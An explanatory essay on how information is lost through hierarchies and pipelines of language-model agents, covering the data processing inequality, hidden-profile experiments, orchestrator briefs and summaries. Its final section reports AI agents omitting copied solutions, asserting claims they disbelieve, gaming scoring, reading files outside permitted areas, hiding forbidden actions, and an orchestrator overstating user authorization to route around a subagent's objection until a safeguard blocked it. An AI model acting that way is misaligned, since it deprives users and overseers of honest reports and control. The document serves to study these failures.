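A hierarchy can be worth having even if much of what its leader intends is lost on the way down. *Long Review*, a blog post about Tullock's book *Economic Hierarchies* (1992), quotes his example of a society of 40 people who each perform ten acts a day. One of them becomes a dictator and puts the others in a hierarchy, with 27 workers at the bottom. If a quarter of his intentions are lost at each of three stages, 42 percent of the workers' 270 acts, or about 114, are what he wanted, compared with the ten he could perform alone. The reviewer objects that Tullock treats the other 156 acts as harmless, when some of them could be sabotage.

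Tullock's example concerns orders going down, but an Econlib article on experts in bureaucracies makes a similar argument about information going up. A larger bureaucracy gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, so in theory there is a best size, which the article does not estimate.

Removing layers doesn't necessarily preserve more of a report. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn compare two ways of managing about 100 workers. If each manager supervises ten people, a worker's report reaches the top in two handoffs, but if each supervises only five, it takes three. If each handoff loses 20 percent of the report, 64 percent survives two handoffs and 51 percent survives three. But managers with half as many people to supervise may listen better. If they pass on 90 percent each time, 73 percent survives three handoffs.

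### What nobody further up can recover

Information theory has an exact result about such chains, the data processing inequality. Let X be the facts, Y a report on them, and Z a second report that someone writes from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. In words, rewriting a report cannot add information about the facts. The same holds for a third report written from the second. The director can't recover the engineer's 10 percent from the words "no objection", however skilled she is.

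The inequality applies only if the writer of the second report has no source besides the first. A manager who calls the engineer, or hears from a second engineer, can know more than the first report contained. Downs thought organizations needed duplicate channels and ways to bypass intermediate levels so that people at the top could check how much the official channel had distorted information.

A shorter report can lose information, in the inequality's sense, without leaving out anything important. Suppose the engineer could arrive at any of eight equally likely estimates: 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. Identifying the right one takes three bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the manager reports only whether the estimate is above 5 percent, he passes on one of the three bits. The director loses two-thirds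 of the information but can still make the right decision every time if it depends only on whether the estimate is above 5 percent.

If he instead reports only risks above 50 percent, he gives the same answer for all eight estimates, so his report loses all the information that distinguished them. Both reports fit in one sentence, but the manager needs to know which decision the director has to make in order to choose the more useful one.

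### When probabilities are enough

A report can fail because its format leaves out what the decision needs, because the sender picks the wrong facts, or because the reader misuses the report. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, call the corresponding requirements sufficiency, selection and utilization, and test them on language models. For example, the Thiokol managers who heard the engineers' whole objection to launching Challenger could only have failed at utilization.

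Chu and Shen mainly used two small open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. They checked some results on Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google. Each task had a yes-or-no answer, and they divided the evidence among agents running the same model. Because they generated the tasks from known probabilities, they could calculate the best possible answer to each one.

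They scored answers by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what turned out to be true. An agent that gives the truth a 90 percent probability loses about 0.11 nats, the unit of this scale. The loss is 0.69 at 50 percent and 2.30 at 10 percent.

Their formula for what disappears when agents exchange probabilities instead of facts is

Δₚ = R\*(P\*) − R\*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P\*)

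Y is the answer, S is the information everyone shares, and U is all the agents' private evidence. P\* is the list of probabilities the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from S and its own evidence. R\* is the lowest average loss achievable with S and the information in the parentheses. So Δₚ is the loss that remains even if every agent reports a perfect probability and the reader combines the reports perfectly. The last part of the formula expresses this loss as the information about the answer that is in the private evidence but not in S or the probabilities.

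In the sensor case this loss is zero. Three agents want to know whether a machine is faulty. Each has a private sensor that is right 70 percent of the time, and all of them see the result of a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection is useless and every sensor indicates a fault. Each agent reports a 70 percent chance of a fault, or odds of 7 to 3. Because the sensors err independently, the reader can multiply the odds to get 343 to 27, a chance of about 93 percent, which is the same answer the reader would get from the sensor readings themselves.

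The reader does have to combine the reports correctly. Averaging them would wrongly give 70 percent. Multiplying the odds would count the inspection three times if it is informative, because each agent has already taken it into account. An intelligence reader would make much the same mistake by treating several articles from one source as independent confirmation. To correct for this with n agents, the reader can divide the product of their odds by the odds from the shared evidence alone, raised to the power n − 1.

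With this correction, both Qwen models' reports led to the right probability in all 32 combinations of readings. The average loss was 0.440 nats, the same as when agents sent their readings. It rose to 0.514 with simple averaging and 0.560 with uncorrected multiplication.

### When two correct reports lose everything

In the connector case, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. There are two types, equally likely and chosen independently. Whichever type an agent sees, the chance of a match is 50 percent, so both correctly report 50 percent. The reader learns nothing from the two reports, although the two facts together would show whether the connectors match. Δₚ is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so all the information is lost. In epistemic logic, the agents have distributed knowledge of whether the connectors match, but neither reports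 which connector it saw.

Chu and Shen tested a more complicated version, in which the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. They used four of the 64 possible combinations to develop the test and the other 60 to run it. Each of the three models answered all 60 correctly when the agents exchanged facts chosen by a fixed rule, and 44 when they exchanged probabilities.

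Even 44 correct answers out of 60, or 73 percent, is barely better than always answering "no". Only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible under the task's rules, so that strategy would be right 72 percent of the time. The probabilities were of some use, since their average loss was 0.479 nats, compared with roughly 0.6 for someone who gave every order the same chance. But it was rarely possible to tell from them which orders would be right. The format was at fault, because the Qwen models had calculated their individual probabilities perfectly.

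A third test mixed the two situations in different proportions. Two agents each had a sensor reading and half of a code, and neither half meant anything without the other. Across nine settings, the formula predicted losses between 0 and 0.693 nats. The losses the researchers measured with the 27-billion-parameter model were all within 0.020 nats of the predictions.

The smaller Qwen model followed the formula less closely. When it received all the facts, it gave 19 invalid answers out of 288, mostly because its stated answer contradicted its stated probability. Chu and Shen penalized invalid answers heavily, and with the penalties included, exchanging probabilities scored better than exchanging facts in six of the nine settings. A format that discards information can therefore do better in practice if the reader handles the fuller version badly, although the size of the penalty exaggerates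 the effect here.

### When it helps to ask first

In the lookup case, one agent has a manual that lists, for each error code, whether a machine needs service. Another agent has the code. If the agent with the manual must send its message first, it can't tell which entry matters, so it has to send enough to answer any question. The number of bits this takes grows in proportion to the number of entries. If the other agent sends the code first, a manual of 64 entries needs only six bits for the question and one for the reply.

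Chu and Shen created 50 manuals with 16 entries and 50 with 64. One agent had the manual, another had a code that identified the relevant entry, and messages were limited to 64 tokens. Both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code spoke first, but only 74 when a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit. When the agent with the manual already knew the code, both methods scored 100, so the advantage came from revealing which entry mattered. For the larger model, having the agent with the code speak first reduced the loss by 0.484 nats more when the code was private than when it was public (95 percent confidence interval 0.421 to 0.548).

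Models that chose the entries themselves did worse than the fixed rule. The rule sent seven entries, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The larger Qwen model sent about five on average and included the right one in 19 cases. The smaller model sent about three and included it in 10. The models' instructions had suggested sending no more than five.

The advantage of asking depended on how the sender wrote the message. When a program packed the yes-or-no entries into a compact code, a whole 64-entry manual fit into about 30 tokens. The larger Qwen model answered all 50 sampled questions correctly from it, without anyone asking the sender first. A sender who doesn't know the question can avoid the problem by sending everything, if it all fits in the message.

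Sending everything can make the right entry harder to find, though. A manual of 1,024 entries also fit into a 256-token message, but the model, limited to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. Nothing was missing from the message, since the same model got all 25 right when the limit was raised to 32,768 tokens. It also got all 25 right when the other agent asked first, and those messages averaged 28 tokens. But the agents then processed about eight times as many tokens in total as a single reader with the full manual and the 4,096-token reasoning limit.

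Asking first also fails if no agent asks. Gemma left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message, and answered 35 questions correctly, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. The smaller Qwen model sometimes left it out too. In the tests where its agents took turns, all 18 of its errors occurred when the code had not reached the final reader. In 17 of them, the reader gave its wrong answer with complete certainty, whereas a director who hears "no objection" may at least wonder what the engineers said.

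One result resembles structural secrecy more closely, because the agents left out a fact by following a rule that was not meant to hide it. In a version of the connector task where agents spoke in turn, the larger Qwen model answered 53 of 60 cases correctly and the smaller one 50. Every error came when a needed fact had not reached the reader, and the same models answered those cases correctly in a control where they had all the information. The first speaker had three relevant facts, which would have taken 19 of its 21 allowed tokens, but a planning guide based on the longest possible fact set a maximum of two. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the larger model's 60 discussions.

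### How far the experiments reach

These tasks are much tidier than real reports. The agents knew the exact probabilities behind each task, every question had a yes-or-no answer, and the relevant facts were listed in advance. An engineer looking at a new kind of damage has none of this. Chu and Shen leave open whether their results extend to more natural tasks and other models. All three models were small, and most of the results come from a single run of each case. The test with 1,024 entries had only 25 manuals, so its exact error rate is unreliable.

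The agents could also leave out facts but not change them, because a program copied whatever they selected, so none could turn a 10 percent risk into "no objection". Their messages went directly to the agent that needed them, with no intermediate layer to summarize them. The experiments therefore measure what can be lost in one exchange, not whether losses multiply as Williamson assumed.

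## Do pipelines of language models lose what their parts hold?

In experiments, groups of language models often miss a conclusion that one model reaches when it has all the group's facts. Usually the agents don't mention facts that only one of them has. Sometimes they do share these facts, but the recipients answer too early, miscalculate or believe a false report instead. All of these experiments use invented tasks, and in most of the experiments the agents talk as equals, while many working pipelines have an orchestrator.

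### Why groups of people miss what their members know

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups pool what their members know. Students read descriptions of candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. The researchers gave some facts to every member and others to only some.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann has eight good qualities and Ben has four. All four members know all of Ben's, but each knows only two of Ann's, with no overlap. So each member sees four points for Ben and two for Ann, although together they know all eight of Ann's. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the facts everyone shares favor the wrong candidate, and the members can see that the other is better only by pooling what each knows privately.

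Discussion favors Ben too. If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group has a 76 percent chance of hearing a fact that all four know, but only a 30 percent chance of hearing a fact that one member knows. The group can therefore hear mostly about Ben even if nobody hides anything. Stasser and Titus's groups tended to choose the candidate that most members had preferred before they talked.

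Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), writing in *Consilience*, report that the meta-analysis found groups discussed much more shared information than private information. Groups with a hidden profile were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

### The same test with language models

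Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this experiment into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

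- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. The group has distributed knowledge of the answer, but no leader can work it out alone.

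Li and colleagues gave this task and two similar ones to groups of GPT-4.1 agents and to 24 groups of four people, who chatted online for 15 minutes and earned money for right answers. The table shows the percentage of people or agents who chose correctly, along with results for two newer models on all 65 tasks. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement the discussion achieved, with 100 percent meaning that groups did as well after talking as they did when everyone had every fact from the start.

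| Who took part | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | The same 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65 | 15.8% | 47.4% | 93.3% | 41% |

The people did worse than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, but they gained more from discussion. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best of the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested. The 15 models averaged 30.1 percent after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts.

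Better reasoning by individual models did not reliably help the group. Versions of GPT-5 did well when they had every fact, but in discussion they did not do much better than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-Mini. Babu and colleagues repeated the test with 15 other models and found similar average accuracy for the group's final choice, at 28.5 percent after a fixed round of turns and 73.1 percent with all the facts. In their tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, did about as well after discussion as the much smaller Mistral-24B.

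GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. Li and colleagues had it produce 200 candidates and kept those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own share. This ensured that agents needed each other's facts, but it did not make the discussions fail, because the researchers chose the tasks before any agents had talked. The tasks are still much tidier than real decisions, since each has one clearly right answer and the instructions for writing them required every private fact to matter.

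A model with all the facts is also an imperfect standard, because its results can understate what a pipeline could have concluded. On a second set of tasks that Babu and colleagues generated, about planning group travel, 12 models averaged 49.8 percent after discussion and 36.6 percent when every agent received all the facts and answered without discussing them. The researchers suggest that agents who talk can bring out and reconcile facts that a model overlooks in a single text.

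### Most private facts never come up

A group can fail because its members don't send their facts or because they can't use the facts they receive. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and attached everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. Both models could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because agents didn't send what they knew.

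In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and with the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They used a program to search the agents' messages for each private fact. It found the fact stated in full 1.7 percent of the time for DeepSeek, 2.4 percent for Llama and never for Qwen. The program could miss paraphrases, so the agents may have conveyed more than these figures show.

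The discussions were nevertheless of little use. DeepSeek chose correctly 25.6 percent of the time after reading a full transcript, compared with 35.9 percent with no notes and 89.7 percent with a list of all the facts. The agents had presumably filled the transcript with reasons to choose the wrong option, since those were the reasons they all shared.

One explanation is that the agents did not know their information differed, but telling them helped only partly. On the three tasks that people had also tried, GPT-4.1 reached 36.7 percent accuracy with the difference mentioned in its instructions and 46.7 percent with instructions to share everything. Longer discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 23.3 percent after 15 rounds and 13.3 percent after 20, although with so few tasks the drop may be due to chance.

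The standard instructions may also have discouraged agents from sharing, because they limited each response to one or two sentences. An agent could have stated its private fact in one sentence, so the limit cannot fully explain why agents didn't share their facts. But an agent that uses both sentences to recommend an option has no room for evidence. If the limit did keep facts out of the discussion, this was a case of structural secrecy, since nobody meant to hide them.

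Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation. With Llama, this raised the accuracy of a model reading the transcript by about 31 percentage points in one test and 25 in another. With Qwen, it made no detectable difference.

Adding agents seemed to make the problem worse. Li and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three GPT-4.1 agents but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. The exact pattern is uncertain because each larger group size was tested on only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

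### Answering before the data arrives

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits computer-generated data among 2 to 100 agents, which must calculate an answer from all of it. In the easiest of its 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, every agent may need data from every other agent.

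They ran 1,620 experiments with three open models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9 percent, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 percent and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2 percent. They counted a run as a success only when every agent submitted the right answer. This standard is stricter than most pipelines need, since a user usually sees one answer from the orchestrator.

A single agent with all the data did better than a group. On the hardest tasks, with enough data for two agents, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80 percent of the time alone and 41 percent as a pair. With enough data for 50 agents, it succeeded 26.7 percent of the time alone, and the group of 50 never succeeded. The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so part of the decline came from harder problems rather than from dividing the work.

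Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were good at communicating but poor at combining what they received. The failures they recorded only partly fit that conclusion. In 112 of the runs they classified, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 90, the agents ended with different answers, and in 86 they had all the data but still calculated wrongly. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

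For example, one agent in a group of 100 submitted its answer after contacting only 28 agents. The missing data was available, but the agent did not wait for it and answered 208 when the correct number was 114. In another run, an agent received the facts but made a small error while adding up the final result, and answered 619 instead of 620.

The agents often organized themselves sensibly without instructions. To find the largest number, they sent their results to one agent, which worked out the answer. But on the hardest tasks, such a leader hurt performance because it received more data than it could handle. An orchestrator could be overloaded in the same way, like Williamson's busy executive who takes on another division. Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

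### One false report among true ones

The agents in these experiments were honest. Yan, Yue and colleagues tested what happens when an agent lies in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026). They wrote 120 short stories about people moving an object and used a program to decide who saw which moves. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and then back to the pantry. Five agents play the characters. Hannah sees the last two moves and Lucas makes the last one, but nobody sees all three.

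Every agent had to testify, and then they held three rounds of discussion. In the honest version, Hannah reported what she saw. In the deceptive version, she tried to convince the others that the turnip was in the bottle by claiming that it had moved there again after the last real move. Other stories used a different lie, such as presenting an old report as recent.

Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5, with little or no time for reasoning. When all the agents were honest, a majority of the four agents other than the key witness chose the right location in 72.5 percent of runs. When the key witness lied, this fell to 14.2 percent. In about half of the failures with a lying witness, most of the four chose the false location, and in the rest they reached no consensus.

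The 72.5 percent is well above the usual HiddenBench result. The tasks and models are different, but the requirement to testify probably helped, as full disclosure did when Li and colleagues required it. When the key witness left without giving any useful testimony, the remaining four GPT-5.5 agents still found the right place in 93 of 120 runs.

They found it in only 37 runs when the witness gave false testimony and then left. So the lie did more harm than losing the witness's evidence, even though the witness took no part in the discussion.

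The true evidence had reached the agents in these runs. Each story had an honest witness to the final move, such as Lucas, and the other agents mentioned the honest witness's testimony about as often as the false testimony. But by the last round, 70.7 percent of their statements endorsed the liar's location and only 25.4 percent endorsed the honest witness's.

They may have been reasonable. If Hannah says she saw one more move, Lucas's account of the earlier move does not contradict her. An agent with no reason to suspect a lie might sensibly believe both witnesses and conclude that the turnip is in the bottle. The experiment therefore measures how much a group depends on its members' honesty, as well as how well they weigh evidence.

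The way honest agents passed on the lie is more relevant here than the lie itself, which is deliberate and so not structural secrecy. Yan and colleagues counted the steps between an agent's statement and the original testimony. An agent who quotes Hannah is one step away, and an agent who quotes that agent is two. By the third round, agents relying only on the false report were 2.7 steps from it on average, compared with 1.3 for agents relying only on the true one. People who hear a claim from several colleagues may not realize that it all comes from one witness, as happened with Curveball's reports on Iraq.

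Grok-4.5 had the best results of the three models when every agent was honest and the worst when one lied. Adding three observers with no evidence of their own reduced the number of groups that settled on the false location but did not help groups find the true one.

### What an orchestrator puts in its briefs

Information can also get lost on its way from the orchestrator to the subagents. In the school heater example, the orchestrator might mention the old wiring to the wrong subagent or to none. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can decide what each subagent needs to know.

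Each of their 110 scenarios describes two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and provides 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model must match the information to the roles. In one version, it lists the information for each role, and in the other, it writes the briefs. Every scenario also contains a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which seems useful when writing the briefs but would not help any subagent.

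A response passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. The 33 commercial models passed 17.2 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best, at 62.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, two newer models from the same company, passed 42.7 and 35.7 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 also did poorly for a model that is good at programming. Models that were newer or better at programming were therefore not reliably better at writing briefs.

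These pass rates may overstate the problem, because a model can make most of its decisions correctly and still have a low pass rate. With four roles and ten pieces of information, a model makes 40 decisions about what to include. If it got each one right 95 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 13 percent of such scenarios.

Many of the errors were also the opposite of structural secrecy, giving roles information they did not need. The average response included about 2.2 unneeded pieces of information, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5. Extra information can distract a subagent, but a missing fact is worse because the subagent may not be able to tell from the brief that the fact exists.

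The researchers wrote the scenarios and decided in advance who needed what information. A program scored the briefs by looking for distinctive phrases from each piece of information, and the researchers checked this method against 716 human judgments. No subagent carried out the briefs, so the scores do not show how often a bad brief would have led to a bad answer.

Their rule that each role should receive only what it needs also has a drawback. By that rule, the subagent comparing heater prices probably does not need to know about the school's wiring, but if it knew, it might notice that the cheapest heater draws too much current. The rule works well when the orchestrator can foresee what each subagent will need, and less well when a subagent might find something nobody expected.

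### What a shortened record keeps

Subagents' reports to the orchestrator and context compaction both leave someone to make a decision from a shorter record, often without seeing the original.

Li and colleagues added a secretary agent that summarized what the others had disclosed in each round. On their 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 3.7 to only 24.1 percent, while Gemini-2.5-Flash groups improved from 17.3 to 71.3 percent. The secretary could repeat only what the agents had said, and both models did better when the researchers made every agent disclose its facts.

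To study what happens after agents have disclosed everything, Imel and colleagues scripted HiddenBench discussions in which every agent stated all its facts. They then shortened each discussion into a memory about 60 percent as long as the full list of facts, and asked a model to decide from this memory alone. In one version, they had a model summarize the discussion and instructed it to keep every distinct piece of evidence, with the conditions, uncertainty and disagreements attached.

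With Qwen, these summaries led to the right answer 51.3 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the complete list of facts. A much simpler method, in which a program copied the facts that the fewest agents had stated, raised accuracy to 88.2 percent.

This method worked because HiddenBench gives the useful facts to individual agents and the misleading ones to everyone. But in a real pipeline, a claim that only one subagent reports may be vital, wrong, or true but misleading.

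To see how much this mattered, Imel and colleagues built new tasks that let them change who knew each fact without changing the facts. In one task, a hospital must choose a company to supply scanners. The best choice, Ostrava, offers a low price and quick repairs, but its scanners once failed a safety test. Its competitor Hallum has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. All of these facts are relevant. A memory that included Hallum's inspection record but left out its slow response to repair calls would contain nothing false but would make the wrong company look better.

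When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, keeping the rarest facts gave the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. When the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private, accuracy fell to between 18 and 40 percent. Averaged over all arrangements, keeping the rarest facts was no better than choosing facts at random.

Keeping the relevant facts did better on average, but it also brought back relevant but misleading facts. When the misleading facts were shared, even a perfect relevance filter did 23 to 31 points worse than keeping the rarest facts. Performance depended most on whether the facts left in the memory favored the right option overall. The agents had sent the necessary evidence, but the memory left part of it out.

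On these tasks, written summaries lowered Llama's accuracy much more than Qwen's, although both small models had the same instruction to preserve evidence and uncertainty. Averaged over all the arrangements, Llama fell from 72.6 percent with every fact to 58.7 percent with a summary, while Qwen fell from 73.1 to 72.0 percent.

The models sometimes misused the record even when it was complete. Each fact in the memory had a label naming the agents that had stated it, and the models gave more weight to facts with several names. But every agent had received the shared facts, so the extra names did not mean that more agents had checked them. In one arrangement where the shared facts were misleading, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 72.8 percent of the time with the labels and 97.2 percent without them.

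The labels sometimes helped. When the useful facts were widely shared, removing the labels reduced Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. The two newer DeepSeek models were less affected than the older, smaller models by whether useful facts were shared or private, but they still did better when the facts were shared.

These experiments shorten a discussion once. An agent on a long task may compact its context many times, building each new summary from the previous one. By the data processing inequality, if one summary drops a qualification, later summaries can't recover it unless the agent has another source. The agent may also need to preserve the user's instructions, such as a request to ask before buying anything. Imel and colleagues gave the deciding model a fresh copy of the task each time, so their results cover the loss of evidence but not of instructions.

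## Do AI agents report the problems they notice?

AI agents sometimes report the problems they notice, but they often leave out things the user would want to know. In Anthropic's tests, a recent model rarely made clearly false statements about its work, but when it had copied a solution, it usually didn't say so. In other cases, agents wrote a problem down and nobody read it. Some of the incidents of 2026 became known only weeks or months after they happened.

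In the school heater example, suppose the safety subagent suspects that a recall covers one of the heaters. It may leave the suspicion out of its report or record it in a log that nobody opens. Or an employee of the company that runs the system may read the log but take a month to call the school. The business manager is equally uninformed in all three cases, but a more candid agent would have helped only in the first.

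### What agents leave out of their reports

Some of the best evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. For the card, Anthropic used an automated checker to search training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that several models shared, it flagged 0.18 percent of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Anthropic designed the checker to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

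Omissions are much more common. Anthropic also gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so more often.

These two rates come from different tasks, and Anthropic designed the second test so that there was something to disclose. Together, though, they suggest that a model can mislead without making false statements. A user who thinks the agent worked out the solution may trust it with a harder problem that has no solution to copy. But a programmer who only wants working code may not care where it came from, so the 70 percent figure does not measure how often agents hide dangers.

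AI models seem to have quickly become more honest about code in at least one respect. The share of dishonest code summaries fell from 65.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6 percent with Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's June system card (2026), as cited by a vendor's blog (Digital Applied, 2026). The later tests with leaked solutions show no such progress. Mythos 5.1 silently copied more often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

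An agent's answer sometimes contradicts what it wrote in its working text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it did not believe when its instructions asked for them. For example, when asked to claim that the moon landing was faked, it recognized in its working text that this was false, judged the claim fairly harmless and made it anyway. Someone who saw only the answer would not know that the model had rejected the claim. In a pipeline, an orchestrator might cause the same problem if it pressed a subagent toward a particular conclusion in its brief.

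Anthropic also looked for doubts that did not appear even in the working text. Its researchers used a tool that produces a description in words from the numbers inside a model at a given point in its output. In some conversations, the descriptions suggested that the model considered a caveat important but left it out. In one coding chat, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that one of two game strategies had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run them. The tool's description at that point included the words "never actually ran it".

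These cases can't show how often this happens, because the researchers mostly chose conversations that their monitoring had already flagged. The descriptions may also be wrong, since they come from another model.

Outside researchers have found a similar gap between agents' work and their reports. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis in which the right decision at some stages is not to proceed. In a blinded audit, experts examined 32 cases in which an agent had gone wrong at such a stage. The final report made a claim the test forbade in 17 cases, but the other 15 reports contained no such claim despite the faulty work behind them. Three language models that judged the same reports agreed only moderately with the experts, so it is risky for a company to leave this checking to another model.

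Asking the agents how candid they are doesn't work well either. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models ten times each, in a multiple-choice question, how they typically present their own corrections. They chose explicit admission in 96.4 percent of their answers, but when carrying out everyday tasks they explicitly admitted mistakes only 22.9 percent of the time. An agent that quietly fixes a mistake may still deliver a good result, but the user doesn't learn that this kind of task gives it trouble.

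Objections can also get lost between agents. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a subagent refused to post a code review without an instruction from the user. The subagent did what a designer would want, but Fable 5.1, the orchestrator, did not report the objection to the user, who could have settled the question. Instead, it tried again with another subagent and overstated what the user had authorized, until an automated safeguard blocked the action. Such cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the model outputs Anthropic monitored.

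Active concealment appears to be rarer still. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, took a forbidden action and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of the model. Such concealment resembles what Vaughan calls individual secrecy. Omitting a caveat because nothing in the agent's instructions or training encouraged it to include one is closer to structural secrecy. A reader who sees only the final report can't tell which occurred.

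### A study of hidden orchestrators

Agents may behave differently when they don't know who is managing them. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested this in 365 runs with groups of five agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Some groups had an acknowledged leader that summarized the discussion. In others, one agent did this in secret, and the other four received its summaries as updates to team policy. The rest had no leader. Fukui ran each arrangement with and without a long set of ethical instructions.

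In 180 of the runs, the agents played people living together under an automated system that made increasingly coercive demands and finally ordered them to expel one member into the freezing cold. In the other 185, they reviewed plans for a piece of software. Fukui planted three faults in the plans for 125 of these runs and none in the other 60.

The main measure, a "dissociation index", was

DI = z(m) + z(p) − z(s)

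where m is the share of the agents' actions that were private monologue, p is the number of protective words they used, and s is the number of sexual words. The z means that Fukui expressed each quantity as its distance from the average run, in standard deviations. Among groups with ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator averaged 0.65 and those with a visible leader −0.34. In the hidden groups, the orchestrator spent 43.7 percent of its actions on private monologue, compared with 11.2 percent for the other agents.

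Fukui's study does not establish that a hidden orchestrator keeps its worries to itself. Fukui had told the orchestrator that the other agents could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly, and its private monologue need not contain any worries. Protective words also raise the index, although the paper's title presents the loss of protective behavior as the danger.

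Fukui acknowledges other weaknesses. Nobody systematically checked whether the word counts matched human judgments of what the agents were doing. The registered plan did not include the comparison between the orchestrator and its workers. Fukui registered the plan a day after finishing the coercion runs, though before analyzing any data.

In the software reviews, the scoring program credited every group that received faulty plans with finding at least one fault, so the way the group was organized made no measurable difference. This result is not very informative, because the program also counted at least one hit in all 60 reviews of clean plans. But the agents used nearly twice as many of the relevant words when the plans had faults, so they probably noticed them. A weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, often missed all three faults in small pilot tests, which is a failure to notice rather than to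 report.

Neither task ended with a person waiting for a report, so the study doesn't show whether a hidden orchestrator makes agents less likely to tell someone about a problem. To find out, researchers would need to give agents a task they sometimes get wrong and count the problems that appear in their working text but not in the message to the user.

### Problems that nobody read about

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI system for research whose agents gamed their scoring on four occasions. In two of them, the agents wrote about it before the human operator noticed anything in the scores. On one task they listed the loophole in their final message under "review risk", and on another an agent stated its intention only in its notebook. Reading the final messages and notebooks would not have revealed the other two. The agents also reported mistakes in the operator's software, including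 a checking program that crashed.

Reading everything is harder in a large company. Anthropic flagged attempts to get answers from outside the permitted materials in roughly 20 to 28 percent of training episodes on tasks it used to compare recent models. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in only about 0.06 percent of episodes on a large group of coding tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but a reviewer would probably have to read hundreds of flagged attempts to find one that succeeded. This problem fits Wohlstetter's idea of noise better than structural secrecy, because even a reader with access to every record would struggle to pick out the important ones.

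An outside partner of Anthropic had a simpler version of the problem while testing Fable 5.1. It found that in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files outside its permitted area. The partner searched for earlier cases only because of this discovery, and learned that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test. Neither model had tried to hide what it did. The partner considered the incident borderline rather than severe, and fixed the weakness.

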